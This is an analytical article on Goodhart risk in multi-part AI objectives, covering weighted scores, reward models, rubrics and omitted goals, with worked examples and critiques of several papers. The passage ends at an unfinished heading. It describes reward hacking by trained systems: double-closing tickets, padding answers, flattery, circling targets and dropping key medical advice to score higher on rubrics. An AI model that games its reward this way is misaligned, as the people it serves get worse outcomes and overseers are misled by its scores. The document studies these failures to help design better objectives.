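# Goodhart Risk in Multi-Part AI Objectives

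## Goals, measures and objective vectors

Goodhart risk is the risk that continuing to increase a measurable proxy for a goal will stop advancing the goal or start to undermine it. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which began in monetary economics and spread to education, public policy and machine learning. AI systems run this risk because they act on scores or learn from them. Builders can't give a system "be useful to the customer" as a quantity to increase, so they have it increase measures that usually accompany usefulness. They often use several measures at once, and the result then depends heavily on which measures they choose, how they add them up and how strongly the system optimizes them.

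### The parts of an objective

The *intended goal* is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. Where they judge the system's options by a list of scores, that list is the *objective vector* and each entry in it is a *component score*. An *aggregation rule* turns the vector into a choice or a single number. A familiar one is the weighted sum

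$$S = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

in which each x is a component score and each w is the weight that the designers give it. They could also take the minimum, so that an option counts for no more than its worst score, or set floors and reject any option that falls below one of them. Anything that the intended goal includes and no component score measures is an *omitted dimension*.

In an invented example, a company runs an AI support desk that can follow any of five reply policies. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained model, that a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. The company wants customers' problems solved for good. It scores each policy out of 100 on tickets closed, speed and customer rating, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Policy A, for instance, gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 61. The last column shows the share of problems still solved after 30 days, which the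 company does not include in the score.

| Policy | Tickets closed (0.5) | Speed (0.2) | Rating (0.3) | Total S | Still solved after 30 days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 70 | 61.0 | 55 |
| B | 68 | 55 | 72 | 66.6 | 60 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 70 | 70.5 | 62 |
| D | 86 | 75 | 62 | 76.6 | 54 |
| E | 95 | 90 | 50 | 80.5 | 41 |

A desk that chooses by the total adopts E, the worst of the five policies for the goal. Even A, which has the lowest total, keeps 14 more problems in every hundred solved than E does. The best policy for customers is C, which has the middle total. The total and the goal rise together from A to C, but from C to E the total gains another 10 points while the solved share drops by 21 percentage points. C therefore marks the *turning point*, the score beyond which the intended goal declines. If the company had tried only A, B and C, the total and the goal would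 have ranked them in the same order, and it would have had no reason to distrust the total.

The 30-day figure serves here as a *reference measure*, a more trusted measure that is kept out of the optimisation and used to check the score. It is imperfect, since a case may well count as solved when the customer gave up and went to a competitor. The *decision pipeline* is the whole chain from stated goal through measurement, aggregation and selection to action and outcome. In the desk's pipeline, the outcome is bad even though the sum is right and the counts can all be right.

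### How a score steers a system

A system that selects scores each of its options and takes the highest. The support desk does this with five policies, and a chatbot can do it by drafting sixteen replies to a question and sending the one that scores best. The score determines which option is chosen but doesn't change the options themselves. *Optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the system pursues the score, is in this case the number of candidates it searches. If it searches five, the winner is probably an ordinary option that happens to be good, but a search of fifty thousand may select something that nobody had in mind when they designed the score.

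Reinforcement learning changes the options themselves by adjusting the policy that produces them. A scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-reward ones more probable. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever was rewarded, including behaviours that no one thought to look for, and the amount of training determines how much pressure is applied.

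For most of what people want from a language model no formula yields the reward, so developers build something that does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The policy then trains against those predictions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

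$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The term after the minus sign is a brake. It measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs.

A *rubric* defines the reward as a weighted checklist. For a support reply, it might give five points for answering the question, three for stating the refund terms correctly and two for courtesy. A *judge*, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A rubric is therefore an objective vector whose components are combined in a weighted sum. When a program can check the criteria, as with unit tests for code or a checker for the final answer in mathematics, developers usually call it a *verifier*.

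Wang and colleagues trace what each of these arrangements loses. A reward model reduces varied, context-dependent preferences to one number. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward. A verifier that checks only final answers gives the same mark to careful reasoning and to a guess with a made-up derivation. Such a verifier measures only a narrow part of the goal, though people tend to trust verifiers most because their verdicts are objective.

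### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Each bank chose the measure of money that had until then shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the British economist Charles Goodhart, acknowledges that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have caused some of this damage anyway. But he noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

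Goodhart meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later explained that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may overlook manipulation of the figure by those they regulate. The first point is also the core of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns real regularities rather than spurious correlations, which readers often miss. These regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

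The best-known wording came later. Keith Hoskin carried the idea beyond economics in 1996, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, in a paper on audit in British universities (*‘Improving ratings’*, published online in 2009), "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had examination results in mind. Once everyone expects a good degree, employers learn less from it about the person who holds it. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but his is more exact about what breaks. Under policy E, the count of closed tickets may be accurate even though its relationship to solved problems has broken down.

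Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar view independently and arguably earlier, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases shows damage to both the indicator and the process. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate and made the courts' sentencing less just.

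Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he acknowledged that Ridgeway doubted it. Designers who use an objective vector rely on Campbell being right. The support desk chose E even though it had three indicators.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's remark covers several failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort by mechanism. They write G for the true goal and M for the proxy, and imagine a regulator who cannot see G and so allows only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. They assume a single metric, but say in a footnote that the case of multiple metrics "follows similar dynamics". This is plausible for a weighted sum, because S is a single number and can take the place of M.

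*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets the tallest players rather than the best ones. Since no proxy matches its goal exactly, this effect is always present, and its size depends on the noise in the scores.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy may relate to the goal differently at extreme values than it did over the observed range. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds above its design limit, so a rule linking measured wind to storm damage fails in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales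 up.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Steele imagines officials who notice that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and who restrict ring sales to slow population growth. Couples still marry and have children without rings. Answer length is a similar proxy in AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

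In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as a supposed event, is the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In machine learning, the trained policy can be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this case in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulated judges and rewritten tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

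The four often occur together, and you cannot tell from a table of scores which of them are present. Policy E's total might come from a lucky month, from a reply style that works for easy tickets and fails for the rest, or from a trick with the way tickets close. The cause is worth identifying because more data would expose a lucky month but would not correct for a trick.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks right as history, because Goodhart was describing people who respond to a target, and the regressional effect would appear even if nothing responded. The effect still belongs on the list for someone auditing a score, because it inflates measured gains. El-Mhamdi and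 Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify by severity instead. In their weak form of the law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm, as moving the desk from C to E does.

### Gaming, honest error and badly stated goals

A score can diverge from the intended goal for more than one reason. One is *proxy gaming*, also called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the goal. Suppose that policy E sends a stock answer and closes the ticket in the same step. A customer whose problem persists has to open a new ticket, which E also closes, so the desk correctly records two closures for the same problem. Gaming does not require intent. The five policies are fixed rules, and choosing the one with the highest total is enough to put this trick into use.

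Honest error is a fault in the measurement that nobody and nothing is exploiting. If only thirty customers answered the survey about E, its rating of 50 might have been 58 or 43 with a different thirty. Such errors fall in both directions and shrink as more customers answer. Selection can make them harmful, though, because an option with a lucky error is more likely to win. We can recognise honest error by measuring again and checking whether the advantage survives. E's double closures are not honest error, because they would appear in every recount.

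A badly stated goal causes problems even when it is measured accurately. Suppose the company's written goal is "problems solved and still solved after 30 days", but the company also wants customers who are owed a refund to get one. A policy that talks people out of refund claims could meet the written goal, on accurate figures, and still dismay the people who wrote it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats bringing metrics closer to the true goal as one of two separate problems that designers have to solve.

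Wang and colleagues also distinguish misspecification from hacking. A reward is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the system towards outputs that score high but serve the objective worse. By these definitions, the desk's score was misspecified from the day the company wrote it, because it ranks E above C, but the harm began only when the desk switched to E. Their survey uses terms more loosely elsewhere, listing "goal misgeneralization" among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. Researchers commonly use that term for a policy that learned from a correct reward but pursues something else in new situations, so repairing the reward would not help.

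A badly stated goal is the hardest of these faults to catch by measurement. The company chose its 30-day figure to match the goal as written, so the figure would look fine while customers went without their refunds. Somebody has to look at what the policy does and ask the people responsible whether that is what they wanted.

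## Goals the vector leaves out

When the scored and unscored parts of a goal draw on the same time, money or space, a system can raise its score by moving resources away from whatever the score does not count. The support desk's score, for example, omits refunds. Checking a refund takes time, so a policy that skips the check closes more tickets in the same hour. If handling refunds properly took no time, a policy could do it without losing anything on speed or tickets closed, and the omission would not by itself hurt the customers who are owed refunds.

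### How a shared budget drains an unscored attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe the state of the world, s, by L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each one. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give the system a proxy that depends on only J < L of these attributes. The system then changes the world continuously, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

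Every unscored attribute is at its floor in any state where this process settles (their Theorem 1). If an unscored attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which would free a little room under the constraint. The system could then use that room to increase a scored attribute and raise the proxy, so the proxy would not be at its maximum and the system would not have settled. This holds for any method of optimisation, but it depends on the shared constraint, because lowering an unscored attribute frees nothing if that attribute uses none of the resources that the scored ones need.

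Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that people can still be better off overall when an unscored attribute falls to its minimum, because they may gain more from the scored attributes than they lose on the rest. Their example of a content recommender shows how that balance can change as optimization proceeds. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' finite attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, the designers score only revenue and engagement quality.

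The paper assumes a chronological or random feed at the outset, with high diversity and well-being. For illustration, let revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100), and let every floor be 0. If the system raises the scored pair evenly, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
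|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small cut in diversity frees enough of the budget to raise revenue by seven times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the same cut raises revenue by an equal amount, and utility peaks at 20. By (7, 7, 1, 1), it raises revenue by only a seventh as much, and utility has fallen back to its starting value. The last step from there raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by almost 2. Because the proxy rises throughout, a team that watched only the proxy would miss the fall in utility.

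Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy must leave utility below any chosen level. The states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one unscored attribute must also be able to keep falling until utility drops below that level.

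Compactness fails when trading one attribute for another can keep raising utility forever. Suppose utility is three times revenue plus well-being, and revenue and well-being can add up to at most 10. Each unit of well-being given up then allows one more unit of revenue, which adds three times as much utility as was lost. A system that scored only revenue would keep raising utility however far well-being fell. Diminishing returns rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms, and C never flattens out.

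The floor determines how bad things get. In the recommender case, the decline stops at 14.1. If the designers had scored three attributes instead of two, full optimisation would have ended at 17.3, short of the peak but better than the start. Lower floors would not change either result, though, because the example uses squares, which rise again below zero. Pushing well-being into the negative would therefore use up budget instead of freeing it. The paper presents the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but the theorem assumes that C rises with every attribute. The example therefore demonstrates a turning point but not the theorem's unlimited loss, which requires a goal whose decline keeps freeing budget for something the system scores.

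### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists had worked out much of this thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them can be measured. Their first example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to drill the basic skills tested.

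In the model, how burdensome the work is for the worker depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, so paying more for one task draws attention from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to these is worth nothing to the owner. They also assume the builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. On a fixed wage, the builder has no preference about how to divide that work and will divide it as the owner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, the builder gives all their attention to speed. The best contract of the kind they consider (a fixed sum plus a share tied to the measure) therefore has no bonus, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

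This would explain why employers use so little incentive pay, which had puzzled economists who modelled jobs with a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite supporting evidence from firms. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores in the same chains typically get no explicit incentive. The firms compared also differ in other ways, so the evidence supports the theory without isolating its mechanism.

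The fixed-wage result applies only partly to AI, because it depends on a worker who does something useful without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in AI is whatever useful behaviour a model has before training on the score begins. By this analogy, a developer who cannot score something vital should optimise everything else less strongly, even the parts the score measures perfectly.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) make the link to AI explicit and ask why the gaps exist. Contracts between people often leave things out. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or if the peas are rotten. Drafters may leave out a contingency because they didn't think of it, because covering it would cost too much, because no court could verify it, or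 because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Each reason has a counterpart in reward design. The most familiar is failure of foresight. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, its researchers didn't anticipate that the boat would circle the targets and never finish the race. An unverifiable contract term corresponds to a reward that no known learning method can implement.

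They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. The parallel is persuasive about why goals are omitted but weaker on motives, as they point out, because a human worker has their own interests, while an AI system's stated goal comes from its designer. They answer that once the stated reward differs from what people value, a system may do well on the reward at people's expense, so the analysis of conflicting interests applies again.

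### A distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the employment model into the terms of AI training. Their paper consists of proofs and conjectures and has no experiments. A task has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them, fewer than N. The system has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, and the quality of each dimension rises with the effort spent on it at a diminishing rate. People place a true weight w on each dimension, and the evaluation places a reward weight r on each dimension that it covers. Wang and Huang then assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities with these effective weights:

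$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is scored}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the *alignment gap*, the degree to which the score drives behaviour in place of the goal the system has taken on from its designers. Wang and Huang's *distortion index* for a dimension is its effective weight divided by its true weight, and all unscored dimensions share the lowest value, 1 − λ. They prove that unscored dimensions never get more than the ideal amount of effort and that the total value always falls short of the best attainable.

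A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose quality in each dimension is the square root of effort, the total effort budget is 100, and both true weights are 1. The evaluation scores only one dimension, with a reward weight of 1. The best split is 50/50, but the system divides effort so that one more unit in either dimension would add the same amount to its own weighted sum. Because quality is the square root of effort, this makes effort proportional to the square of the effective weight. At an alignment gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, so effort divides in the ratio 1 to 0.25, or 80/20.

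| Alignment gap λ | Effort on scored / unscored dimension | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 / 45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 23% |

A small gap loses almost no value, because the two dimensions return nearly the same amount near the ideal split. Even a system driven wholly by the score would lose only 29%, since the scored dimension still has some value. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the true weights. If the unscored dimension were essential, as the builder's attention to detail is for the homeowner, a plain sum would badly understate the harm.

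The case also shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The scored dimension's index here is exactly 1 at every gap, yet at a gap of 0.5 it gets 80 units of effort when 50 would be best. Whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others, because all dimensions share one budget. With these square roots and a gap of 0.5, the threshold for too much effort is about 0.79. The index is still useful for ranking dimensions by how far their effort is from the ideal, at least when extra effort pays off similarly in each.

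Wang and Huang use it to explain familiar faults such as flattery. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing false one, the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the trained system flatters. Similarly, the system can neglect a dimension that a rubric lists but covers thinly, because its reward weight is low. They argue that developers could compute the index before deployment by differentiating the reward model to get the reward weights and asking experts for the true weights. The first step is difficult because a reward model takes text as input. Its derivatives describe the effect of changing the text, so somebody still has to decide which changes amount to one more unit of accuracy.

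### Coverage as tools are added

Wang and Huang's boldest claim concerns agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as search engines and databases. They argue that evaluation covers a share of quality that falls towards zero as the number of tools grows. Each tool adds at least one dimension (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did the agent pass the right result from one to the other?). With T tools and a fraction α of pairs interacting, the number of dimensions is at least

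$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of T. If every dimension needs a check of its own, and the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of T, the covered share must shrink.

The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on α, the share of tool pairs that interact. Suppose a developer can run five checks per tool. If every pair interacts, coverage is about 91% with ten tools, 10% with a hundred and 1% with a thousand. If one pair in a hundred interacts, coverage is complete with a hundred tools, 83% with a thousand and about 10% with ten thousand. The proof also needs α to stay constant as tools are added. If each tool interacted with at most ten others, regardless of the total, the number of interacting pairs would grow only in proportion to the number of tools, and five checks per tool would always cover at least 83% of dimensions. Wang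 and Huang defend the assumption by noting that agents with wholly independent tools would gain nothing from combining them. That rules out an α of zero but not an α that falls as tools are added.

Wang and Huang also assume that each interaction needs a separate check. One could object that a single end-to-end test, such as whether the right refund reached the customer, responds to a mistake at any step. They reply that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. This reply counts the scores an evaluator produces instead of the qualities that affect them. Their own model adds the scored qualities into one sum, and if that sum included every dimension at its true weight, the system would divide its effort perfectly. A real end-to-end test is unlikely to get all the weights right, and a single score makes it harder to trace which step failed.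 But both problems concern the quality of a particular test, which can't be judged by counting its outputs.

A further step takes them from falling coverage to worsening distortion, and they have not proved it. They cite their earlier proposition, which establishes that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete but does not establish that the loss grows. Extending the square-root case to many equally important dimensions, with an alignment gap of 0.9, gives these losses:

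| Share of dimensions scored | Value lost if each scored dimension has reward weight 1 | Value lost if reward weights always add up to the number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 23% | 26% |
| 1/10 | 42% | 65% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 89% |
| 1/1000 | 4% | 96% |

In the middle column, the loss shrinks again when the evaluation covers very few dimensions, because those dimensions take little of the budget and the system spreads the rest evenly. In the last column, the same total reward is concentrated on fewer and fewer dimensions, and the loss keeps growing. Wang and Huang's conclusion therefore holds if the total reward stays the same however few dimensions are scored. This is plausible, since developers often rescale rewards to a standard size, but the axioms do not include this assumption.

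The number of dimensions depends partly on how an analyst divides up quality. Wang and Huang accept this, and say that their results hold for any division that leaves some dimension unscored. This is true of the basic result, but the share of dimensions covered changes with the division. Their testable prediction, that giving the same base model more tools should worsen quality on a set of held-out dimensions, avoids this problem. Testing it would be more informative than the result for infinitely many tools, because deployed systems have a finite number.

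Such an experiment would also need a value for the alignment gap. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. This could be badly misleading for a trained policy, because a model that learned to neglect refunds during training may neglect them just as much when nobody is scoring it, and the comparison would then give a gap near zero. An analyst could instead infer the gap from behaviour. In the two-dimension case, an 80/20 split implies a gap of 0.5 if both true weights are 1. If the true weight of the unscored dimension were 0.5, the same split would be almost exactly what people wanted, and the gap would be close to zero. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a system that ignores part of the goal from one whose designers care less about that part. The analyst has to know the true weights and have some measure of quality on the unscored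 dimension, and developers who had these could often add the dimension to the score.

### When a proxy is unhackable

These models all describe a loss under limited resources. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy could be safe in every environment. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy can rate two policies as equal when their expected true rewards differ, but it can't reverse their order.

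In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0 points), although the owner gets twice as much from the second plan. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms also depends on the exact values. A proxy that treats all rooms alike is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

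Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that omissions are harmless when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. This condition is too weak when the included rooms differ in value. If the attic is worth 5, the bedroom 5.5 and the kitchen 1, a proxy that omits only the kitchen ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, which are actually worth 6. When a proxy keeps the true values of the included rooms, the omission is harmless only if the omitted value is no larger than the smallest nonzero difference in proxy value between any two plans.

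Even the safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns 0.5 on average and is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

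The argument uses lotteries between the best and the worst policy. As the chance of the best one goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise smoothly from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore matches one such lottery on the proxy and one on the true reward. If these are different lotteries, one halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two lotteries must be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike. A separate proof reaches the same result for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it holds even if only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The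 support desk chooses from a finite list, but its score is still hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It counts any reversal, even one between policies that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot might in principle solve climate change and earn no reward for it, but this is not a worrying case. A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and the theorem provides no estimate of how likely or serious hacking would be. But it does rule out defending a proxy by its form alone. Leaving something out and calling the rest a narrow task does not make the reward safe to optimise without limit.

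A later definition is less demanding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Under the resulting test, as described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. The recommender's proxy would count as hackable, because utility starts at 16 and ends at 14.1. With three attributes scored, utility would end at 17.3 and the proxy would not count as hackable, even though the recommender had passed a better state on the way. This definition is useful for judging whether optimisation has made things worse than before, but it misses value lost after the turning point whenever the result still beats the starting policy.

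### Updating the proxy and limiting impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two responses to their result. One is to forbid the system from changing any unscored attribute. If the proxy values the scored attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. In the recommender case, though, this rule also prevents any improvement. Diversity and well-being at 7 each use 98 of the budget's 100, and the scored pair can't do better than 1 each with the remaining 2. Utility stays at 16, which avoids the fall to 14.1 but also rules out the peak of 20. The rule would help more if some resources were unused. It is also hard to implement, because the designers have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list.

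The other response is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, people score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the system improve them for a while, and then choose again or switch it off. At the recommender's start, these attributes are again revenue and engagement quality, but this time people stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and keep a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each short stage raises utility if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unscored attribute only to gain something on the scored ones. Without that assumption, the system could in the worst case destroy diversity for almost no gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they do.

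Combining the two responses gives the strongest guarantee. People score the most and least sensitive attributes, hold the others fixed, and repeat. In the recommender case, they could first score revenue and diversity, which moves the state from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raises utility from 16 to 18. Scoring engagement quality and well-being next raises utility to 20. In the model, this process always converges to the best possible state.

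All of these updates need information that the original score lacked. Deciding when to prioritize well-being requires someone to observe how far it has fallen and how much that matters, but it was left out because it is extremely hard to measure. The method is more practical for attributes that just take a lot of work to measure, like the diversity of a feed. A platform that can't assess diversity for every recommendation may be able to assess it once a month and revise the score before the loss grows large.

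When a goal can't be measured even occasionally, Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests changing the job itself. They find that an employer can restrict what a worker does instead of paying for results, and that restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. They also recommend grouping easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. For the support desk, this would mean moving refund claims from the queue to a separate process that is not scored on speed. Time spent on refunds would then no longer count against the policy that handles everything else.

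## How combining scores rewards the wrong trade-offs

Suppose the support desk adds refunds to its score and can measure them perfectly. It still has to decide how much extra speed makes up for a mishandled refund, and a weighted sum applies the same rate in every case. If speed has a weight of 0.2 and refunds a weight of 0.1, five more points on speed always make up for ten fewer points on refunds, even when the desk is already fast and almost nobody gets a refund. Developers who train on rubrics usually combine scores this way, which can favour outputs that nobody would choose, even when every component score is accurate.

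### How easy criteria make up for an essential one

A rubric for medical answers might have one critical criterion worth 5 points, such as sending the user to emergency care, and four easy ones worth 2 points each, such as a reminder to drink water. An answer that meets only the four easy criteria scores 8/13. An answer that meets the critical criterion and one easy one scores only 7/13, although a doctor would prefer it. This problem is called *compensation*, because points from some criteria make up for points lost on another. The designers could prevent it here by giving the critical criterion more than 8 points. With thirty criteria, they would have to make each critical criterion outweigh all the non-critical ones combined.

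*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training on medical rubrics, explains why optimisation favours compensation. If a policy meets criterion i with probability p, its expected reward under a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so each criterion pays at a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet and whatever else the answer contains. In the invented rubric, raising the chance of meeting an easy criterion by 25 percentage points earns as much as raising the chance of meeting the critical one by 10. The critical one takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not have, while almost any language model can already write a reminder to drink water. The study presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what a training algorithm will do.

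The researchers checked the incentive before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the 100-point reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1. An answer could therefore drop its main advice, name one more medical term and score higher.

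They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This common algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less probable.

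The test was HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind that training used. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model applied both sets. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

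### Grouping criteria that must all hold

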